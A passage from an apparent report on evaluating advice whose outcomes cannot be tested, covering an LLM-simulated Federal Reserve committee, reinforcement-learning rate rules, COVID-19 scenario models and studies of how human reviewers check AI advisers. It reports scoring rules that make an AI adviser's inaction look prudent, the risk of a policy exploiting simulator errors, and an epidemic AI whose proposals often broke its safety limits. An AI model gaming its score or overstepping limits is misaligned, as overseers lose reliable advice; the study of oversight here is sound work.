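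This is good evidence against plain copying but much weaker evidence that the simulation can forecast, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed cut rates by a total of one percentage point in 2024 and three-quarters of a point in late 2025, and otherwise left them unchanged. Forecasting "no change" at every meeting would therefore have been wrong by about 8.0 basis points on average after the cutoff, which is slightly better than the simulation. Before the cutoff, it would have been wrong by about 13.1, which is much worse. The simulation got the direction right at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026, and "no change" would have been right at 17.

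The simulation's lead over the simplest possible guess thus nearly disappears at meetings whose outcomes the model can't have read. One explanation is leakage, meaning that the model had already read the outcomes of earlier meetings. Another is that the simulation predicts precise rates, such as 3.56%, and so makes a small error whenever rates are left unchanged, as they often were in this period. Twenty-two meetings are too few to decide between these explanations.

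Leakage can also be subtler than a memorized decision. A model trained on accounts of 2008 has information about the crisis at the end of that year, and a biography written afterwards may include how a member voted. The developers also know the history, which is a problem for any hindcast.

Forecasts made in advance avoid these problems, and Kazinnik and Sinclair have started recording them. On 10 April 2026 they predicted a federal funds rate of 3.5% for the April meeting and 3.75% for June. The Fed held rates at both meetings, in a range with a midpoint of 3.625%, so they count the first forecast as wrongly predicting a cut and the second as wrongly predicting a rise. A later version of the simulation, which includes their corrections, gets both right, but they describe those results as retrospective. They committed to publishing each forecast in the week before the meeting, starting in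 July.

The July forecast in their paper, 3.583%, was close, as the Fed held rates again that month, according to the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026). In September the Fed raised rates for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75 to 4%, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). The committee kept that range in October, as the Fed's chair announced in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). In April the researchers had forecast 3.75% for September, a rise half the actual size. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it will take a long time to tell whether a forecaster is skilful or just lucky.

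### When the committee may have been wrong

The backtest scores advice by how closely it matches the committee's actual decisions, so better advice can get a worse score. The January 2022 meeting may be an example. Inflation was already high, but the Fed kept its rate near zero, at 0.125%. The simulated committee chose 0.42%, which is one of the dozen largest errors in the backtest. Many economists have since argued that the Fed waited too long to raise rates. If they are right, the simulated committee's higher rate was the better policy.

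Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation for "what if" questions, such as how the committee's membership would affect interest rates if unemployment rose while inflation stayed above target. They replaced four of the twelve members with officials who had favoured higher rates, then with four who had favoured lower ones, and the two year-end rates differed by 168 basis points. This result can't be checked against history, because no two differently composed committees have ever been given the same economy. Kazinnik and Sinclair could compare only the amount of disagreement at a single meeting with the archives. The simulated members' preferred rates spanned 45 basis points at the first meeting, compared with between 13 and 100 at three real meetings in the 1970s. The 168-point gap comes from such differences building up over four meetings.

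Such results also depend on how the researchers build the simulation. A renewed oil shock moved the simulated rate by 4 to 12 basis points in the July version, but by about ten times as much in earlier drafts. No real outcome can show which estimate is closer to the truth. Kazinnik and Sinclair's March slides for *Synthetic FOMC* (2026) present AI agents "not as replacements for policymakers" but as tools for modelling how policy gets made. The backtest supports that use better than it supports following the simulation's advice.

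### Performance in a simulated economy

A system that learns in a simulated economy might improve on a committee's decisions, rather than only imitate them, because its score depends on what happens to inflation and output. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) estimated equations for the US economy from quarterly data for 1987 to 2007. A learning program then repeatedly set the interest rate in that simulated economy, adjusting its rule to keep inflation and output close to their targets. Hinterlang and Tänzer report that, when a neural network represented the economy, their nonlinear rules cut the central bank's loss, a measure of how far it misses those targets, by over 43%.

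The figure applies to a model of the economy inferred from how Americans behaved under the policy of those 20 years. To evaluate the new rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer assume that the equations "remain unchanged", which Lucas said one could not take for granted. The data also end in mid-2007, so they contain nothing like the financial crisis that soon followed.

Economists built dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models partly to deal with this. A DSGE model starts from assumptions about what households, firms and government want and expect, so their behaviour can change when the policy does. In the invented economy above, a DSGE model could have shown expected inflation climbing to 4% and unemployment returning to 5%. Hinterlang and Tänzer also compared their rules in DSGE models and found signs that the rules were robust.

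That is a better test, but it replaces one assumption with another, since standard DSGE models assume that people understand a new policy at once and work out its consequences correctly. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, proposes using learning programs to represent people with limited reasoning ability. A policy that works well when everybody understands it immediately may work less well while people are still learning, so the overseer has to judge which assumption about the public is more realistic.

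The score also depends on choices, and an invented case shows how much they matter. Inflation is 2 points above target and will stay there if the bank does nothing. A rate rise would hold output 1.5 points below its target for a year and, after six months, bring inflation down to 1 point above target. Each quarter's loss is the square of the inflation miss plus the square of the output miss.

- Over two quarters, doing nothing costs 8 and raising rates costs 12.5.
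- Over eight quarters, doing nothing costs 32 and raising rates costs 23.
- Over eight quarters, with misses in output counting four times as much, doing nothing costs 32 and raising rates costs 50.

All three lines show scores for the same action in the same economy. An adviser trained on the first or third score would learn to recommend doing nothing.

Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, ran into this problem. They connected a small language model to six simulated economies, where it chooses an action, sees the simulated result and chooses again. They have not yet filled in their tables on how well the trained model performs. But they did try out the scoring with actions that they picked by hand, and a lower loss is better:

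| Scenario | Action | Size | Weighting | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Cut rates | 0.05 | Standard | 216 | 219 |
| Recession | Cut rates | 0.50 | Standard | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation | Raise rates | 0.05 | Hawkish | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation | Raise rates | 0.50 | Standard | 369 | 378 |

Cutting rates in a recession, as a textbook would recommend, worsened the score, and the larger cut worsened it more. In stagflation, when high inflation accompanies a weak economy, raising rates helped slightly in one test and hurt in the other. The size and the weighting both changed between those tests, so we can't tell from the table which change reversed the result. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal blame the short period over which they measured the loss, because the benefits of a rate change arrive later than its harms. That is plausible, and the invented case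 works the same way, but they haven't yet reported results for the same actions over a longer period.

Their full reward also subtracts a penalty for every action as soon as the adviser takes it. They warn that this can make doing little look safer than an intervention whose benefits arrive several quarters later. Someone who reads only the trained adviser's recommendations could mistake its inaction for prudence. An overseer should therefore ask for the scoring formula as well as the score, and check whether the recommendation changes when the formula covers a longer period or uses different weights.

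### Advice that works in more than one model

Economists disagree about which model of the economy is right, and they may never settle it. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, looked for a policy that would work tolerably well whichever model is right. They found good interest-rate rules for each of four models of the US economy, then tested each model's rules in the other three.

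The rules that travelled best were simple. In each period the central bank changes the rate by

*a* × (average inflation over the past year − target) + *b* × (output gap),

where the output gap is how far output stands above or below what the economy can sustain, and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. A rule of this form that they had tuned to one model came close to the best achievable result in the others. Complicated rules, which respond to more variables, did hardly any better in the model they were tuned to and typically did poorly elsewhere.

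An overseer might accept a rule that does slightly worse in one model because it does much better in others. Suppose a complicated rule has a loss of 10 in the model that produced it, and 30 and 45 in two rival models, while a simple rule has losses of 12, 14 and 15 in the same three models. If the overseer considers the two rivals equally likely, the complicated rule has the lower expected loss only if the overseer is more than 92% sure of the first model, and few economists would claim that much confidence in any model.

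A rule learned by a neural network is at the complicated end of the range of rules, so its improvement in the economy it was trained on is the least informative number about it. Its developers should also report its losses in models not used in training, alongside those of a simple rule. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal plan something similar. They intend to report the results for each simulator separately, along with the worst result, so that an average can't hide a very bad result in one of them.

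Testing a rule in several models shows only whether it is robust to the ways those models differ. The four models in the 1999 study differed in many ways, but in all of them people anticipated future policy correctly. Levin and Williams later included a model in which people base their expectations on past experience, and rules that suited the forward-looking models could do very badly in it. They still found compromise rules that worked acceptably in every model, provided that the central bank cared about output as well as inflation. As with climate ensembles, a model with a different assumption about how people form expectations is more useful than several that share the same assumption.

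### What central banks use AI for

Central banks mostly use AI for work that comes before a decision. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, a 2026 brief by Araujo, Bruno and other staff of central banks and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes four main areas of use. Economists use language models to extract indicators of economic sentiment from text and to search archives. Forecasters use related methods to estimate inflation, unemployment and output. Statisticians use them to classify data and find anomalies, and supervisors use them to review documents about the banks they oversee. The brief does not describe any use of AI to recommend interest rates.

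Central banks' adoption of AI is uneven. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* reports that in a late 2024 survey, 33% of central banks were discussing internal uses of AI extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. In April 2025, the BIS reported that many were still in an early phase of adoption. Use has grown since then. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a BIS report from October 2026, still described AI mainly in terms of interest and potential.

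These uses can affect a decision even though no AI system recommends one. For example, a committee may never learn what a summary left out. Araujo and colleagues warn about uncritical reliance on "black box" systems, dependence on a few outside companies, and the risk that AI-generated content will become too uniform across the financial system.

Coding agents now also do some of the economic modelling. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) provides written workflows, verified specifications of standard economic models and a tested reference library for an ordinary coding agent to follow. Reviewers can check the agent's model against the verified specification without waiting for any economic outcome. Economists still have to decide whether a standard model suits the question.

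## What did COVID-19 show about judging advice that changes its own outcome?

People who hear that a deadly virus is spreading change what they do, just as investors do when a central bank speaks. In an epidemic the results show within weeks, which ought to make advice easier to judge. The best-known case is *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which a team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The team used CovidSim, the simulation whose code later became controversial, to project deaths under several policies. These are the figures for Great Britain if each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others:

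| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart from others | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone, close schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

Under suppression, distancing and closures would start whenever intensive care admissions passed a threshold and stop when admissions fell. A lower threshold would lead to fewer deaths. The measures would be in force for roughly three-quarters of the two years.

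Ferguson and colleagues concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". Their projections alone could not support this recommendation, because the team had explicitly left out the ethical and economic effects of each policy. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson (2023) accepts that the sentence "clearly proposes a policy strategy".

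Britain locked down a week later, and the 510,000 deaths did not happen. Some critics have called the figure alarmist.

### Was the 510,000 a failed prediction?

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen under given conditions, such as how many intensive care beds patients would need if schools stayed open. Ferguson notes that epidemic forecasters usually look only a few weeks ahead, because behaviour and policy change too much after that. Scenario modellers look further ahead by assuming what those changes will be.

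An observer can check a forecast when its date arrives, but a scenario projection describes what would happen under a given condition. If that condition never occurs, no outcome can show that the projection was wrong. *Report 9*'s projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour on their own, a situation the report called unlikely.

People often describe the figure as a self-defeating prediction, but that term has a narrower meaning. Let Y(q) be the number of deaths if an adviser publishes the forecast *q*, and Y(∅) the number if the adviser stays silent. The forecast is self-defeating if

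q = Y(∅), but Y(q) ≠ q.

It would have come true if nobody had heard it, and it turns out false because people did. (A self-fulfilling prediction is the reverse: it would have been false if nobody had heard it, and it comes true because people did.)

An overseer who rewards only accuracy can end up preferring the adviser whose forecast leads to more deaths. In a hypothetical epidemic, 100,000 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast. For every 10,000 deaths in a published forecast, people take precautions that save 6,000 lives, so a forecast of q deaths results in Y(q) = 100,000 − 0.6q deaths. An adviser who publishes 100,000 will see 40,000 deaths and look badly wrong. An adviser who publishes 62,500 will see 62,500 deaths and get a perfect score, although 22,500 more people will have died than under the first forecast.

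Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths is better described as a projection for a scenario that never occurred than as a self-defeating prediction. A self-defeating prediction would have come true if it had been kept private. By mid-March, hospitals were filling up and many European countries had already imposed strict measures, so people in Britain would have taken precautions even if Imperial hadn't published its report. Ferguson believes the British government had in effect decided on suppression the day before publication.

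The closest thing to a test came from countries with fewer restrictions. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020 and then lost 0.25% of its population in November and December, equivalent to about 160,000 people in Great Britain. This is good evidence that voluntary precautions don't always prevent a very deadly wave. It can't confirm the figure of 510,000 deaths, because Bulgaria's population and hospitals differ from Great Britain's.

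### Checking the assumptions instead

Later data could test many of the assumptions that went into *Report 9*. Ferguson's statement lists several that were wrong:

| Assumption in March 2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Infections double every 3.8 to 5 days | They doubled at about the fastest rate in that range |
| 4.4% of infected people need hospital care | About 3% did in the first wave |
| A stay in intensive care lasts 10 days | The typical stay was much shorter |
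| Children catch the virus as easily as adults | Under-14s caught the first variant less easily |
| Everyone who is severely ill goes to hospital | Over 3,000 people died at home, and many more in care homes |

These errors biased the report in different directions. The virus spread faster than the report assumed, which made suppression harder, so only the strictest package in the report could have been expected to work. Stays were shorter and admissions fewer than assumed, so the report overestimated peak demand for intensive care.

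An overseer can correct each assumption and see whether the recommendation changes. *Report 9* rejected mitigation because peak demand would exceed the available intensive care beds at least eightfold. If 3% of infected people need hospital care instead of 4.4%, and the rest stays the same, peak demand would still be about five and a half times the number of beds, so the case against mitigation still holds. Shorter stays would lower demand further, but Ferguson says that all the errors together did not change the conclusion.

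One important assumption couldn't be corrected this way. The team left out spontaneous changes in behaviour because nobody had a validated model of them, and Ferguson's statement suggests there was still none three years later.

### The disputes over CovidSim

Much of the public criticism was about the program rather than its assumptions. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Ferguson as saying the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". The team had adapted it from a simulation of pandemic influenza, and the paper argues that such reuse needs an explicit case that the model and its parameters suit the new disease. That demand is fair, because outsiders can't challenge a model effectively if only its author understands it.

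*CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided files for reproducing the report's results. The files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone outside the team reruns the code and compares the output with the published results. The certificate shows that the published numbers came from the program, but the program could still contain mistakes.

Comparing separately written programs is a better way to catch coding mistakes, because two teams are unlikely to make the same one. According to Ferguson, the Imperial team later got almost identical results for the UK from a much simpler model, and a group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine got very similar results. A bug is therefore unlikely to have produced the main conclusion. But the agreement is weak evidence that the models were right about behaviour, because epidemic models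 of that time typically assumed that people change their habits only when a policy makes them.

The results also depended on the program's inputs. *Report 9* varied how easily the virus spreads and how many intensive care cases would trigger the measures. Across these variations, it projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths over two years under the strictest package, compared with 410,000 to 550,000 without any measures.

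Ferguson says that with more time the team would also have varied its assumptions about how well each measure works, especially social distancing and household quarantine, but the program took a lot of computing to run. How well those measures work depends on how the public responds to advice, which is hard to know before giving the advice. Varying the inputs also cannot reveal an error in the model's structure.

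### Scoring scenarios after the event

Scenario projections can be scored if some of their conditions come close to being true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of modelling teams that advised American health agencies, published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Four to nine teams contributed to each round, projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two values of one uncertain factor, such as how many people get vaccinated, with two values of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

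Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. They did this in three steps:

1. They checked whether reality fell between the low and high values that the scenarios assumed. It did for 14 of the 19 factors that they had enough data to check.
2. They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant in the country. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what happened. This left 292 weeks.
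3. They compared the projections for those weeks with the actual numbers of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

Unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Omicron variant arrived so abruptly that the Hub cancelled an additional round before releasing it.

The table shows how the Hub's combined projection performed in the weeks that remained. The error score penalises ranges that miss the outcome and ranges that are needlessly wide. A ratio below 1 means the Hub's projection did better than the alternative.

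| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the Hub's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| The same for a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error compared with assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models clearly helped, though a 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The comparison with the four-week forecasts puts the Hub at a disadvantage because those forecasters had seen more recent data for most of the period. It also favors the Hub in one way, because Howerton and colleagues chose the closest scenarios afterwards, while a forecaster gets only one attempt.

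The Hub's projections were worst when officials most needed help. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, its middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time. It also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though its scenarios had correctly bracketed how easily Delta spread. That error came from the models or from something important the scenarios left out, such as how quickly vaccine protection would fade.

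If the method had separated the two kinds of error perfectly, the scenarios closest to reality would have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections that used less realistic assumptions, or that continued after a new variant had taken over, scored as well or better, so some good scores were probably luck.

This is about the best evaluation of scenarios so far, but Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check any of the assumptions about restrictions in three early rounds. They also did not try to assess the difference between a scenario with an intervention and one without it, which is what a policy adviser has to estimate. Suppose a team projects 1,000 deaths with a vaccination campaign and 1,600 without. The government runs the campaign and 1,020 people die. The first projection was good, but the claim that the campaign would save 600 lives depends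 just as much on the second, which nobody can check because the campaign went ahead.

### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

That problem remains unsolved years later. In November 2025, after hearing from 166 witnesses for this part of its work, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier. Its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), says that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

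The Inquiry calculated the number by applying a modelled estimate, that deaths would have been 48% lower, to the actual death toll. The estimate came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. In its executive summary, the Inquiry said that modelling had "established" the result.

In its letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected that this wording overstated how certain the estimate was. More fundamentally, it found that the Inquiry had presented the 23,000 as the effect of imposing only the mandatory lockdown a week earlier, although Ferguson had confirmed that the model also brought forward by a week the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March.

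The difference could be large. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that infections double every four days until the voluntary measures begin, then every seven days until lockdown a week later. Starting only the lockdown a week earlier removes one seven-day doubling, so the epidemic is half the size when lockdown starts. Starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier removes a week of the faster growth, so the epidemic is 70% smaller. Whatever the real growth rates were, if the voluntary measures slowed the spread at all, an earlier lockdown on its own would have saved fewer lives than the model's estimate of 48%.

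In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive and that the main report had used more careful language. The Inquiry kept its finding, which Connah said rested on all the evidence and not on one model. On the second point, Connah answered that the paper had not made its counterfactual clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". This is an unconvincing defence of the number, but the broader finding that acting earlier would have saved many lives doesn't depend on that number.

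Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports stronger objections from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that many people had already cut their travel and contacts before 23 March. Both points are reasonable. They also say that the estimate was not a peer-reviewed study, which is hard to reconcile with the watchdog's finding that it came partly from an academic paper. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored published research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths at all. But those studies also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, usually by comparing places that differed in many ways besides their policies.

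School closures show how weak such comparisons can be. England kept schools open in its second lockdown, in November 2020, and infections still fell, though more slowly than in the first. This difference does not isolate the effect of closing schools, because by then schools had adopted safety measures and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading. Ferguson judges that closing primary schools probably had a limited effect and that closing secondary schools and universities mattered more, but says the effect is hard to assess even now.

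### Asking several models to rank the options

A government choosing between policies may not need exact numbers if it can find out which option is best. In mid-2020, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 groups with 17 models to compare four ways of reopening workplaces in an imaginary US county of 100,000 people. The models' combined results over six months were:

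| Option | Infections (median) | Days closed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |
| Reopen two weeks after cases peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Reopen when cases fall below 5% of the peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Stay closed | 82% fewer | 184 |

The groups ran their models in two rounds and discussed anonymous results in between. The discussion revealed misunderstandings that would otherwise have looked like scientific disagreement. In the first round, the groups gave different numbers of closed days even for the option of staying closed throughout, because they had started counting from different dates. The version of the third option they received also had a threshold of 1%, but cases never reached it in several models, so the organisers raised it to 5%.

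In the second round, the models mostly agreed on the ranking but disagreed widely on the numbers. The agreement surprised Shea and colleagues, given how little anyone knew about the virus. But part of it may come from an assumption the models share, because any model in which open workplaces mean more contacts will tend to rank the options from strictest to loosest. Ranking measures that work in different ways is a harder test. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* uses such a case, in which four simulations of foot-and-mouth disease compared vaccinating animals with several ways of culling them.

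Shea and colleagues had hoped that reopening workplaces when cases fell to 5% of the peak would protect health almost as well as keeping them closed, but it did not. Every option that led to fewer infections also kept workplaces closed for longer, so the models could not identify the best option until someone decided how much a day of closure was worth.

The researchers then compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had stayed under stay-at-home orders. The median county had 48 deaths, compared with a projection of 73, and the middle half of the projections ran from 12 to 228. That is a reasonable match, but it covers only the option those counties chose, so it can't confirm the ranking, which placed staying closed above reopening.

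### AI systems that advise on epidemics

Some recent AI systems only forecast. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes PandemicLLM, a language model that reads policy texts, genetic data on variants and case numbers, then predicts which category the trend in a US state's hospital admissions will fall into. Anyone can check these forecasts once the admissions data arrive. But if officials acted on them, a warning that led to effective measures would count as an error, and retraining the model on those outcomes could teach it to stop giving useful warnings.

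*SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a system that forecasts epidemics and also estimates how a policy would change them. A language model extracts policy events from text, and an epidemic model with explicit assumptions calculates their effects, so reviewers can inspect how the system represents each measure. The researchers tested its forecasts on three real outbreaks: one on a cruise ship, one of influenza in a school and one of COVID-19 in a school district. They had to test its estimates of policy effects on 27 synthetic epidemics, where they knew the true effect because they had created it. Good results on these epidemics show that the method can recover an effect when the epidemic behaves as the researchers assumed.

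In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model recommends measures for each US state, and a second, learned model predicts how infections, admissions and deaths would respond. The language model can then revise its recommendations, and it keeps written lessons from earlier simulated epidemics. On real US data from the Omicron wave, the system's policies reduced estimated hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59.3% compared with the states' actual policies.

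Those policies were never put into practice, so hospital records cannot confirm the figure. The admissions under the new policy are the learned model's estimates. The model learned the effects of restrictions from a period when governments often tightened rules because infections were rising, which raises the same problem as interest rates and inflation. Memon and colleagues give 406 admissions per 100,000 people under the historical policy and 1,544 with no intervention, so by the model's estimates the historical policy prevented about 74% of admissions. An overseer should ask for independent evidence of that effect before considering the further 59% reduction.

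Memon and colleagues recognised that a policy might score well by exploiting errors in the learned model. On a synthetic dataset, they reran the policies in the simulator that had generated the data. The system kept its advantage, reducing admissions by 25.5% in the simulator compared with 22.0% in the learned model, and all six methods they compared ranked in the same order. This is useful evidence that the policies weren't just exploiting the model's errors. But the test can't reveal a structural error in the simulator, and it can't be repeated on the real US data, which didn't come from a simulator.

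Overseers can check some of the system's behaviour without knowing any outcomes. Its designers gave it limits based on public health rules, such as a ban on closures disproportionate to the threat. Across 2,640 decisions on the US data, only 59% of its proposals stayed within these limits. Most of the rest kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining, which has few downsides. About 2%, or roughly 50 decisions, were what Memon and colleagues call unsafe departures, which the system is designed to pass to a person for approval.

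The least reassuring result came when Memon and colleagues took lessons the system had written during Omicron and applied them to a simulated first wave, in which nobody was immune. Outcomes were 12.1% worse. The lessons predicted little benefit from stricter measures, so the system did too little. Memon and colleagues recommend writing separate lessons for each type of outbreak, but a new pandemic would have no earlier waves of that disease to learn from. They also say that all their tests are retrospective and cannot replace an evaluation in real use.

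## Can human reviewers and institutions catch bad advice?

EpiWorld's designers want a person to approve its most dangerous proposals. Many plans for using AI safely include a similar step, which protects people only if the reviewer can tell bad advice from good. Researchers have often tested this ability, but almost always on questions with known answers.

### Checking an adviser that is usually right

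In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on reviewers who know less than the AI system they are checking. They told participants that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Each question had two possible answers. The topics were surgery, two areas of law and Lojban (an invented language), so few participants would have known the answers already.

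In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers the chatbot gave when the researchers asked it directly. One of those four answers was wrong for each participant. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, participants reached the right answer 72 times out of 192 (38%), which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

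The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In 40, the participant had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by asking in several ways. More capable models would probably contradict themselves less often, so this way of catching errors may stop working.

Half the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they began. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

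The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those who received suggestions scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Ten more people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

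Online research made the 106 participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer on most of the questions. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, and a reviewer who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion too. For example, an SAI plan could cite forty published simulations accurately and still recommend injecting at the wrong latitudes.

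Participants in both experiments recorded their own estimates before they saw anything from the AI system. People often recommend this precaution, but it was not enough here. An institution could also keep some reviewers from seeing the AI system's answer at all, as with the group of ten. Ten people are too few to show that this works, and these reviewers would probably do worse on average than an adviser much better than GPT-4. But they would be less likely to repeat the adviser's mistakes.

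### Do training and experience help?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even experts trained to evaluate AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors given flawed recommendations would have done better with none.

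*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 46% and 20%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

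The opening run of ten good suggestions has a close parallel in policy. An AI adviser could earn a central bank's trust with months of accurate inflation forecasts before anyone asks it whether to change the inflation target. Those forecasts would be good evidence of its forecasting ability but much weaker evidence that its advice on the target is sound.

AI recommendations can also lower how much evidence people want before saying yes, and expertise may not prevent this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured this effect separately from people's ability to distinguish good cases from bad ones. Experts distinguished them better than novices, but AI recommendations led both groups to require less evidence.

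Checking also takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people also defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify independently, and an SAI plan is among the hardest things to verify.

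Reviewers of untestable advice should often conclude that nobody knows, and access to AI seems to make people less willing to do so. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but they almost never did once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI attempted more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have abandoned some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

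### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An earlier review by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. The exact figures in the new review are somewhat uncertain because they average very different tasks, and because AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits.

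Human reviewers can do worse than the AI alone, partly because they reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI system was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of it. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but didn't help them tell whether it was correct.

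An institution that simply told its reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore reject good advice along with the bad. Reviewers need to learn when to be sceptical, and they usually learn this by finding out afterwards whether the advice was right.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the earlier review by Vaccaro's team and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI system but no such feedback, the people and the system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range of uncertainty includes zero. No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences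 between the studies could explain the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The two results are compatible because an explanation can lead people to follow a good AI system more closely, so they do better than they would alone, without helping them notice its mistakes.

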